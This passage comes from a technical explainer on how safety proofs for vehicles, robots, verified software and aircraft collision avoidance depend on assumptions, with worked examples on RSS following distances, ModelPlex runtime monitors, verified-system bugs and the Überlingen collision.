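or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

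Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of travel at the initial speed. If the front car could stop instantly, the 25 metres would not be subtracted and the required distance would be 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with no limit on B, a car must treat every car ahead as standing still, which prevents normal traffic flow.

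When the distance falls below d, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked by computer that this prevents rear-end collisions. Their invariant compares where the two cars would stop if the rear car braked at b and the front car at B. The front car's stopping point never moves backwards as long as that car brakes no harder than B, and the rear car's stopping point never moves forwards while that car brakes at b or harder. So if the rear car's stopping point is behind the front car's when the rear car begins to brake, it stays behind. The formula for d leaves enough room for the response time before braking begins.

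Making one car responsible for each gap also simplifies driving among many cars, because a car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this could fail if a front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, since it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

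The remaining rules forbid reckless cutting in, require caution where visibility is limited, and forbid drivers from taking the right of way when others have not given it. A final rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, so a car with the right of way may not drive into someone who fails to yield. But the evasive manoeuvre only has to work on the assumption that the other driver carries on as before.

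A car can obey the rule for a proper response whatever other drivers do, as long as it detects the danger and its brakes work. This guarantee covers only the car's own conduct. The proof that the car will not hit the one in front needs B. If all road users obey the rules and stay within the assumed limits, the model implies that there will be no accidents. Nistér, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia make a similar argument for their own system in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. They write that nobody can guarantee safety regardless of what others do, but that a car can avoid contributing to an unsafe situation.

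The claim about responsibility is also less rigorous than the claim about collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, derives both for a simple driving scenario. It presents the argument about responsibility as informal because the principles of responsibility have no formal definition. It still describes such arguments as valuable for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and for assigning liability.

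### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable?

IEEE, a professional association that publishes engineering standards, addressed the choice of limits such as B in its standard 2846. The standard requires developers to consider behaviour by other road users that is "reasonably foreseeable". In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines this as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The method has four steps:

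1. Describe a common driving situation, such as following another car.
2. List the quantities that govern how each other road user moves, such as speed, braking and response time.
3. Keep those that could bring the road user closer to the automated car.
4. State a limit for each of them.

When one car follows another, the only assumption on the list is that the leading car brakes no harder than some maximum. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes assumptions about speed, rate of turn and response time.

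The standard gives these limits as symbols, without numbers, and sets no pass mark for any scenario. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how developers can choose values for the limits and check them against their safety targets.

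Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about others. A few regulations contain such values. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, any braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre. In January 2022, IEEE described these as the only such assumptions in regulation. Where no regulator has set a value, the developer must choose one.

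Developers also run the group that writes the standard. In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) lists the group's eight active voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Uber and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Companies have the relevant data and expertise, but they also benefit from limits that let their cars drive less cautiously.

The data support a wide range of bounds on pedestrian speed. IEEE's literature review lists maximum speeds from 1.8 metres per second for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 metres per second for people running across the road. For the ground robot in the earlier table, these speeds give passive safety distances of 2.9 and 15.6 metres.

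*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) sets values for some of the standard's limits by taking the largest value of each quantity observed in nearly three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading vehicle never braked harder than about 2.0 metres per second squared, a fifth of the German figure. The drivers probably had little reason to brake hard. Even if future cases resemble these, the chance that the next one exceeds the observed maximum could be as high as 1 in 329, which is far too high for a safety limit.

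The table shows what different limits would mean for the two cars travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Assumed maximum braking of the front car (m/s²) | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 81.5 m |
| 10 (German rule) | 61.5 m |
| 8 (the example above) | 56.5 m |
| 2.0 (campus data) | 0 m |

The zero is wrong even if the front car never exceeds the limit, because the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. With a limit of 2.0, the rear car has the better brakes and stops sooner, so its stopping point is behind the front car's from any starting distance. But the cars would collide while both were still moving.

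In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found this gap and derived a correction, which gives a distance of 6.1 metres in the example. The theorem is not false, because the original proof explicitly assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, but it would be an error to use the formula with limits that violate this assumption.

### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

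Koopman and colleagues' main objection concerns the values of b and B on a real road. A car's braking depends on the friction coefficient μ between its tyres and the road, and on how hard the car presses on the surface. On a downhill slope, the car presses less hard and gravity also pulls it forwards. If θ is the angle of the slope and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the greatest possible deceleration is

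g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

With μ = 0.7 on a level road, the maximum deceleration is about 6.9 metres per second squared. A 10% downhill slope reduces it to 5.9. With μ = 0.1, a typical figure for ice, it is zero on the same slope, so the car cannot slow down and no following distance is large enough. A bend reduces braking further, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

A car that allows for the worst case everywhere is unusable. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 metres per second, a car on ice must stay more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. Other drivers would not tolerate that gap on a dry summer day. Even a large distance may not prevent a collision. In one of their examples, the front car slides through an icy valley and up the far side, then slides back down into the car behind it.

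The rear car cannot determine how well the front car brakes, since the front car's owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The front car may hit a fallen boulder and stop much faster than any brakes could stop it. Koopman and colleagues also note that sensor errors have no firm limit, so a run of bad measurements always has some chance of causing a crash.

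Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded this work and employed Weast. The paper presents the work as part of a joint project to test and improve RSS. Weast also chaired the IEEE group that wrote standard 2846 for more than two years, until 2022. The objections were therefore meant to help make the model usable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. These parameters help only if the car knows which surface it is on. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as flat dry road or steep road with possible ice. Each has its own limits, and so its own following distance and proof. The car uses whatever evidence it has to decide which domain applies. It might switch to a domain that allows for ice when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Traffic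 would never move if the car treated every parked car as hiding a child, but it might slow almost to a halt when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". They argue that it separates safety within a domain, which an engineer can prove, from the uncertain question of whether the car has chosen the right domain. This helps because engineers can test the choice of domain on its own and improve it with better sensors or weather data. But the probability of a crash now depends on how often the car chooses wrongly, and Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of that choice to future work. Conditions may also change after the car has begun to brake, when it is too late to increase the distance.

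### Crashes that the guarantee permits

Suppose the rear car in the example follows at exactly the required 56.5 metres and the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, as the rules allow, and then brakes in a straight line. The next table shows how fast it hits the front car if only one assumption is wrong.

| What happens | Speed of impact | Does the rear car obey the rules? |
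|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | no impact | yes |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 6.3 m/s | yes |
| Front car hits a boulder and stops instantly | 14.1 m/s | yes |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 11.0 m/s | no |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond instead of 1 | 11.6 m/s | no |

In the boulder case, the rear car makes a proper response but still hits the front car at about 50 kilometres per hour. Under a literal reading of the model, the front car is responsible because it slowed down faster than B. A court might well disagree, and the injuries are the same whoever is responsible. The rule on evasive action helps only if the rear car has room to swerve.

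The last two rows involve no misbehaviour by others. A guarantee about the machine's own conduct still requires its brakes to work, its sensors to detect the danger in time and the road to provide enough grip. For a passively safe ground robot, the equivalent premises are its braking rate b and reaction time ε. Mitsch and colleagues extended their proofs to cover bounded sensor and motor errors, and runtime monitors can check some premises during operation, but someone still has to supply those bounds. They are easier to justify than limits on human behaviour because engineers can inspect and test their own machine. Road grip is an exception, since it can change from one metre to the next.

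Passive safety also does not prevent all harm. It limits injuries, because a person who walks into a stationary robot is usually hurt less than one hit by a moving robot. But a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire, or a car that stops on a railway crossing, can satisfy the guarantee and still endanger people. Preventing this would require a safe set that accounts for where the machine stops, and often new assumptions about what others will do next.

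The choice of B affects both how many crashes happen and who is considered responsible for them. If a developer sets B at 8 instead of 10, the car can follow 5 metres closer. If a driver ahead then brakes at 10 and the car hits them, the car is not at fault under the model, even though it would have avoided the crash with B set at 10. A low count of at-fault crashes may therefore only mean that the developer chose lenient limits. Counting all crashes, regardless of fault, avoids this problem.

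## Can a system notice in time that its assumptions have failed?

Worn brakes or an icy road can invalidate a self-driving car's safety proof, but the car can test the proof's assumptions as it drives by comparing how hard it brakes with how much it slows down. If it slows less than the proof assumes, the proof no longer applies, and the car can switch to a more cautious controller. This helps only if the mismatch appears while that controller can still prevent harm.

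### Turning a proof into a check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a general method for deriving such checks. An engineer first proves offline that every run of a model is safe. The model covers both the controller's permitted choices and the physical response. While the real system runs, a *monitor* tests whether the model allows the step from each measurement to the next.

In the one-variable example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.6. If w is at most 0.45 in size, the largest invariant interval is ±0.75. To stay inside it whatever w turns out to be, the controller must bring 1.2x + u to within 0.3 of zero. Let x⁺ be the next measured state. The model allows the step from x to x⁺ if

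- |u| ≤ 0.6 and |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.3;
- some w with |w| ≤ 0.45 satisfies x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w.

The last equation holds only if w = x⁺ − 1.2x − u, so the second condition becomes |x⁺ − 1.2x − u| ≤ 0.45, which a computer can evaluate from measurements. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to do this kind of elimination for models with differential equations. The conditions that the prover can't prove in advance become the monitor. For a ground robot's controller, the resulting formula had 108 operators and took about 23 seconds to derive.

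By the central theorem, if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the check, then every measured state is safe and lies in the invariant. This follows because each passing pair is a step of the model, so the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the offline proof covers all such runs.

Simpler checks are less useful. A test of whether the state is safe detects a problem only after a failure. A test of whether the state is in the invariant can also come too late, and it may miss evidence that an assumption has failed. For example, if x = 0, u = 0 and the next state is 0.6, the state is still within ±0.75, but the disturbance was 0.6, which exceeds the assumed bound. The ModelPlex check detects this immediately.

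An alarm shows that the proof no longer applies, which does not always mean danger. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a dropped ball. A proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height, assuming it loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so they fail the check derived from this model. But losing speed makes them bounce lower, so the safety claim is still true.

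### Checking the action and checking the result

The first condition in the example involves only x and u, so the monitor can catch a violation before the control takes effect, and the system loses no safety. At x = 0.5, u must lie between −0.6 and −0.3. If the main controller proposes u = 0, the monitor rejects it and the fallback applies −0.6 instead.

The monitor can check the second condition only after the disturbance has acted, because the condition involves x⁺. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can suspend itself when a check fails. In a physical system, they write, "there is no way of reverting time". Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool that compiles monitors into machine code and has the same limitation. The compiled program corrects unsafe control actions but can only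 flag physical deviations.

ModelPlex includes a simulation that shows both kinds of check. A controller adjusts the flow into a water tank every 2 seconds, and the level must not exceed 1. At 4 seconds the controller requested too much inflow. The monitor rejected the request before it took effect, and the fallback drained the tank. At 12 seconds an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 per second began. The monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the next cycle started, and the fallback again kept the tank from overflowing.

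The second rescue depended on spare room in the tank. If the controller had chosen a flow that would bring the level to exactly 1 by the end of a cycle, as the model permits, the extra inflow would have raised the level to 1.1 before the next check.

### What the fallback assumes

The 2018 paper proves a recovery theorem for each kind of violation. After a bad control choice, a verified fallback keeps the state in the invariant as long as the physical system follows the model. For a physical violation, the theorem shows that the state would have stayed in the invariant if the fallback had taken over from the last state before the violation and the physical system had then followed the model. A real fallback has to start from the state the system is in after the violation.

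The table below shows how much room the fallback has in the one-variable example if the controller was already steering as close to zero as it could when the unexpected disturbance arrived.

| Size of x before the violation | Largest disturbance that leaves the state within ±0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 |

When the state is at the edge of the invariant set, there is no margin for a violated assumption, so the alarm comes only after the state has left the interval in which the fallback can keep it safe.

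ModelPlex addresses this with a *prediction monitor*, which tests each proposed action against a larger deviation than the original proof allowed for. To prepare for a disturbance of 0.6, the controller must keep |1.2x + u| at or below 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. It can do this from any state within ±0.625, the same region an engineer gets by counting violations and allowing one spike of 0.6. Ordinary disturbances then move the state no further than 0.6 from zero, which is inside that region, so the controller can remain prepared indefinitely. Preparing for 0.75 would require it to aim exactly at zero on every step, and it cannot prepare for anything larger.

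The designer therefore still needs a bound on the violation. The ModelPlex paper by Mitsch and Platzer says that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system may be infinitely far from the model.

After the alarm, the fallback keeps the state within ±0.75 only if later disturbances stay at or below 0.45, and at least one disturbance has already exceeded that bound. The system cannot tell from a single alarm whether a brief shock caused the violation or disturbances of 0.6 have become normal. After a brief shock, the old bound may hold again. But if disturbances of 0.6 are now normal, no controller can keep the state safe indefinitely, however promptly it takes over.

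### Sensor error and slow drift

The monitors described so far assume exact measurements. A real sensor would almost never report exactly the water level that the model predicts, so they would raise constant false alarms. The monitor in the 2018 paper therefore checks whether the measurements have a possible explanation. Suppose the sensor is never wrong by more than Δ. A pair of measurements passes if, according to the model, some true state within Δ of the first could lead to a true state within Δ of the second.

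This tolerance lets some violations through. If Δ = 0.02 in the one-variable example, the disturbance calculated from the measurements can differ from the real one by up to 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.044. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must accept calculated values up to 0.494, so a real disturbance of 0.538 may go undetected.

Such a miss does no immediate harm if the controller leaves enough margin. The theorem requires the controller to ensure that all states within Δ of the measurement are in the invariant, for every disturbance and sensor error that the model allows. A passing check then proves that the true state is in the invariant, even if the disturbance was too large. But with Δ = 0.02, the largest interval that meets this requirement shrinks from ±0.75 to ±0.55, and with Δ above about 0.023, no interval meets it.

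Comparing only successive measurements can also miss a slow drift. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which is modeled as constant, with Δ = 0.1. Two measurements of the same speed can therefore differ by at most 0.2. Readings of 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 would raise no alarm, because each differs from the last by only 0.08, and the readings could keep rising this way undetected. In general, a change of up to 2Δ(n + 1) can go undetected over n steps, which is 2.2 after ten steps in this example.

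The remedy is to track which true values are still possible. The first reading implies a speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second a speed between 0.48 and 0.68. After the third, only speeds between 0.56 and 0.60 fit all the readings. The fourth requires at least 0.64, so no constant speed fits and the monitor raises the alarm. This *rolling state estimator* stores only the two ends of the interval. It still cannot detect a drift so small that some constant speed fits every reading.

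These results all require sensors whose errors never exceed Δ. A broken sensor can report a plausible constant speed while the other aircraft accelerates. The paper leaves these faults to other methods, such as comparing several sensors.

### A premise that changes with every image

When a neural network estimates the state from camera images, the possible error depends on the image. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a safety filter for such systems that also allows for an attacker who alters the image. At each step it does the following:

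1. Assume that the attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε, and compute bounds on the estimates the network could have produced from the original image.
2. Widen these bounds by the network's known maximum error, which gives a set of possible true states.
3. Accept the proposed control if it keeps the system in the largest robust control-invariant set from every possible state, under every allowed disturbance.
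4. Otherwise, apply the control with the best worst case over those states.

The safety proof has two main premises. The first is that, in each region near the edge of the invariant set, pushing the control in one direction never reduces safety, wherever in the region the true state is. Engineers can check this offline. The second is that whenever the filter intervenes, all the possible states that need protection lie in one such region. The filter has to check this while running, because the same change in pixels can shift the estimate much more for some images than for others.

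In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second on a runway that extended 10 metres either side of the centreline. An attack on the images made the aircraft leave the runway unless the filter was used. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, which fit within the 0.1 seconds between the controller's actions.

If the second premise fails, the theorem provides no safe replacement. Suppose the image is so ambiguous that the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway. Steering left is correct only if the aircraft is near the right edge. The filter can detect that its guarantee no longer holds, but it may have no control that is safe in both cases. The runtime check also assumes that the attacker changes the pixels by at most ε. If the change is larger, the calculated set may not contain the true state, and the check can still pass.

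### Delays and false alarms

The 2018 paper measured how accurately its monitors classified steps in simulation, usually over 100 runs of 50 steps. With perfect sensors, they classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the water-tank steps that raised no alarm complied with the model, and 93% of the compliant steps raised no alarm. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%. A false-alarm rate of 7% per step means three or four false alarms in 50 compliant steps, which would be disruptive if each one triggered an emergency stop.

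False alarms are harder to avoid when the premise is a probability distribution, because no single observation can contradict it. Suppose the disturbance in the one-variable example is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, and the monitor raises the alarm when the size of the disturbance exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation then doubles to 0.4. The controller aims each next state at zero, so a disturbance above 1 pushes the state out of the safe set.

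| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms before the change | Average delay after the change | Chance that the first alarm comes from a disturbance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 370 steps | 7.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.8 | 16,000 steps | 22 steps | 27% |
| 1.0 | 1.7 million steps | 81 steps | 100% |

The highest threshold produces almost no false alarms, but every true alarm coincides with the failure it was supposed to prevent. A test that combines many observations can detect the change more efficiently, but those observations take time to accumulate.

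In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) found that a simulated racing car struggled to satisfy a ModelPlex monitor all the time because the model left out some effects. A cautious fallback intervened too often, slowing the car at every small violation and disrupting its driving. The researchers added a second check that computes all the positions the car could reach in the near future.

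If the ModelPlex check fails but the short-term check shows that the car cannot hit anything in that period, the main controller stays in charge. The fallback takes over only if both checks fail, and steers towards a stored state that passed both. This reduces unnecessary interventions but requires more assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume that a state satisfying the long-term check is always within reach, and that the vehicle model is accurate to within a set tolerance. The short-term prediction also relies on a vehicle model.

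### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor checks only the variables in its model. The water tank's monitor uses level, flow and time, so the tank wall can corrode while every check passes. A robot may measure its distance from every obstacle it detects and still miss a glass door. The ModelPlex theorem still holds in these cases, but it guarantees only that the water level stays in range or that the robot avoids the obstacles in its model.

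Some hidden changes eventually affect a variable that the monitor does measure. Worn brakes, for example, reduce a car's deceleration. But the monitor can detect this only when the car brakes, and gentle braking may not reveal it. In the one-variable example, suppose the maximum control has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. While the state stays near zero, the controller needs only small corrections and every step looks normal. At x = 0.75 the controller commands −0.6 but gets −0.4. If w is 0.45, the next state is 0.95 and the monitor finally raises the alarm. The fallback now needs the full control that the system has lost, and with a limit of 0.4 no invariant interval exists for disturbances of 0.45. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing brakes and motors at full strength before they are needed.

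A system can also miss events that occur between measurements. A water level may rise above its limit and fall back before the next measurement. Ruling this out requires a bound on how far the real rate of change can depart from the modelled one, and the measurements cannot provide that bound.

### When an alarm comes with a guarantee

Rejecting a bad action preserves the original guarantee if the state is still in the invariant, the proof permits the fallback action, and the physical model holds for the next step. Monitoring therefore suits controllers that nobody can verify, such as neural networks, when engineers understand the machine itself well.

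After a physical violation, the guarantee survives under stricter conditions:

- The monitor measures everything that matters to safety, with bounded error.
- The deviation before the fallback acts has a known limit.
- The controller has kept enough distance from danger to absorb a deviation of that size.
- The fallback's own premises hold from then on.

In the ModelPlex paper, Mitsch and Platzer promise only "earliest possible best-effort mitigation" if there is no bound on the deviation. Such mitigation can still prevent many accidents, and they add that engineers should revise the model if violations are frequent.

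The last condition is easiest to meet when the fallback leads quickly to a state that needs few assumptions to remain safe. A ground robot that stops on a level floor no longer depends on its steering, its predictions or an accurate model of its motors. It still needs working brakes and enough room to stop. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, so its fallback has to keep it flying with whatever sensors and controls still work.

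## What has happened when the assumptions of trusted systems failed?

A monitor cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down, and people often discover such assumptions only when a system fails. The best-documented cases include failures in verified server software, aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars. Because investigators rarely report on systems that work for years without trouble, these cases show how guarantees fail but are little help in judging how often they fail.

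### Bugs in verified server software

A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep shared data consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems that were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

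The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted writes to disk and simulated operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in total.

| Location | Bugs | Effect on the proof |
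|---|---|---|
| Interface to unverified software | 11 | Still valid, but an assumption about the network, disk or memory was false |
| Specification | 2 | Still valid, but for a weaker claim than users might expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | Possibly no valid proof at all |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

Verified code reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of ordinary code, and the proof depends on assumptions about how that layer behaves. The proof for Chapar, a verified data store, assumed that every message between servers arrives exactly once. But its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client stored a value and then a newer one under the same name, and a duplicate of the first message later overwrote the newer value. Another client could then read a reply to the newer value but not the value itself, the kind of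 inconsistency Chapar was meant to prevent.

The transition relation had no step for a duplicate message. Chapar's theorem is still true, and its developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the assumed communication properties hold.

One bug crashed verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server had to list all the missing entries. The function that built the list came from verified code, but it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

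Nine of the eleven interface bugs could make servers crash or hang, and six could produce incorrect results. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar covered only the correctness of results, not whether the servers would keep running, so a crash could make the service useless without contradicting the theorem.

The specification bugs had not caused any wrong results, but they would have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, which many applications need, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

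The tool bugs were potentially the most damaging to the proofs. In IronFleet, the prover crashed because the package contained incompatible libraries. The build program stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message about the crash and reported every program as verified, including one that asserted a falsehood.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that verification helps. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. But they offer a plausible reason for the difference, which is that an error in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain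 a matching error.

Ordinary testing can find many of the remaining problems. The researchers' test tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs, mostly by checking assumptions at the interface rather than the verified code. The researchers caution that three systems are a small sample and that they may have missed bugs in components they examined less closely, such as the operating system.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports on a more recent effort to prove that widely used code in the Rust programming language is free of certain memory errors. The project found no previously unknown memory-safety flaws, but it did find missing safety annotations, incorrect comments about what makes a function safe to use, and misleading documentation. These are errors in what users are told about the code, so they resemble the specification bugs in the earlier study. Because this project verified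 existing code, whereas Fonseca and colleagues audited finished proofs, it does not show whether verified systems have become more reliable.

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that errors of this kind will persist as verification spreads. If designers are wrong about which inputs a program can trust, a proof will confirm that the code follows their mistaken specification. A team under pressure to release may also weaken a specification until the proof succeeds. The paper recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

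### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Above 20,000 feet, this instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The system is meant to prevent a collision even if air traffic control has failed, but its design assumes that no crew will manoeuvre against its advisory.

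On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

- At 21:34:49, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- At 21:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed.
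- At 21:35:03, the controller repeated his instruction.
- At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reported that both systems had issued their advisories as designed. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed their first advisory accurately. The logic was therefore correct for this encounter, but it rested on the false assumption that both crews would do so.

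The Tupolev's crew was following its flight manual, which called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide also described the system as a backup. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions. Either rule might have worked if both crews had used it, but because they used different rules, both aircraft descended.

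A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller instead of TCAS, while the other aircraft was following its own TCAS advisory to descend. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that crews always follow TCAS, but their recommendations came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

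In both cases, the assumption failed in the situation the system was built for. TCAS issues an advisory when normal separation has broken down, which is also when a controller is likely to notice the danger and give an urgent instruction. A compliance rate measured in calm conditions could therefore overestimate compliance in these encounters.

### How often pilots follow advisories

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, measured compliance for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. They used 12 months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They counted every advisory that met their criteria, whether or not anything went wrong, so their figures avoid the bias of accident reports.

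The study covered 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Under a strict standard, which requires the aircraft to have reached the specified vertical speed, crews had followed 37.9% of them after 8 seconds. Of the advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55.1% after 12 seconds. Under a second standard, which allows five seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic acceleration afterwards, the figures were 55.0% after 8 seconds and 53.7% after 12. In roughly another 30% of cases, the aircraft manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly.

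Crews complied less often with instructions to climb or descend, no more than 33% of the time under either standard. Under the second standard, about 5% of crews moved the wrong way. Crews also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one.

Advisories are rare enough that pilots get little practice with real ones. The data contain about one first advisory per 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

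The figures do not directly measure collision risk. A weak response may still provide enough separation, and in 84% of the encounters only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. The radar updated only every four seconds, so the timing of each response is uncertain. The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, but it did confirm that following the advisory increased the vertical distance between the aircraft.

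Sometimes TCAS could not issue an advisory. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes in a mode that warns of traffic without giving instructions, and 1.4% reported that TCAS was not operating.

### Designing for crews that do not comply

After the Überlingen collision, regulators tried to ensure that crews would follow advisories, as the system assumes. The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its rules on following them from November 2003, and national authorities revised their training. The radar data show that crews still did not follow advisories reliably. Airbus has since described an autopilot function that helps crews follow advisories, and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

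Engineers also changed the logic so that it depends less on both crews complying. They had developed a modification before the accident. According to BFU, it would have reversed the Boeing's advisory during the descent, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. TCAS version 7.1, published in 2008, allows more such reversals.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. If each crew independently follows its advisory with probability 55%, both do so in 30% of encounters and at least one does so in 80%. The calculation is rough because most crews that did not follow their advisories responded weakly instead of doing the opposite. A reversal also requires the compliant crew to change direction correctly, which the radar data suggest is difficult.

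Early proofs about ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. At Überlingen the other aircraft was changing height, so such a proof would not have applied. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead treats an encounter as a game in which the other aircraft, the *intruder*, makes its own decisions.

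In the basic model, the system issues an advisory, the pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own. The proof identifies starting positions from which the pilot can always manoeuvre to keep the intruder outside a zone with a radius of 500 feet that extends 100 feet above and below the pilot's aircraft, even if the intruder interferes. Some models also let the intruder change its horizontal direction.

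Two assumptions remain. The first is that the intruder's vertical acceleration cannot exceed a known physical limit, like a pedestrian's top speed. That limit must be low enough for the pilot's aircraft to counter the intruder's manoeuvres. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy can guarantee an escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

The second assumption is that the pilot of the protected aircraft cooperates. At Überlingen, the game could have represented the Tupolev's descent as an intruder's choice when analysing the Boeing's options, but it would not have protected the Tupolev from its own crew. The specification for ACAS X assumes that pilots respond within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of gravity or more. Crews met Michalski and Drozdowski's second standard, which uses the same figures, only about half the time.

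*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) has the system infer from radio calls or from how the intruder flies whether the intruder is compliant. In its example, the permitted risk of error is one in ten million per encounter, and the system needs two supporting observations before it may assume compliance. This resembles the belief-space filter for pedestrians, but with an explicit limit on the risk of a wrong inference. The risk calculation still depends on how reliable each observation is.

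### Waymo's freeway suspension

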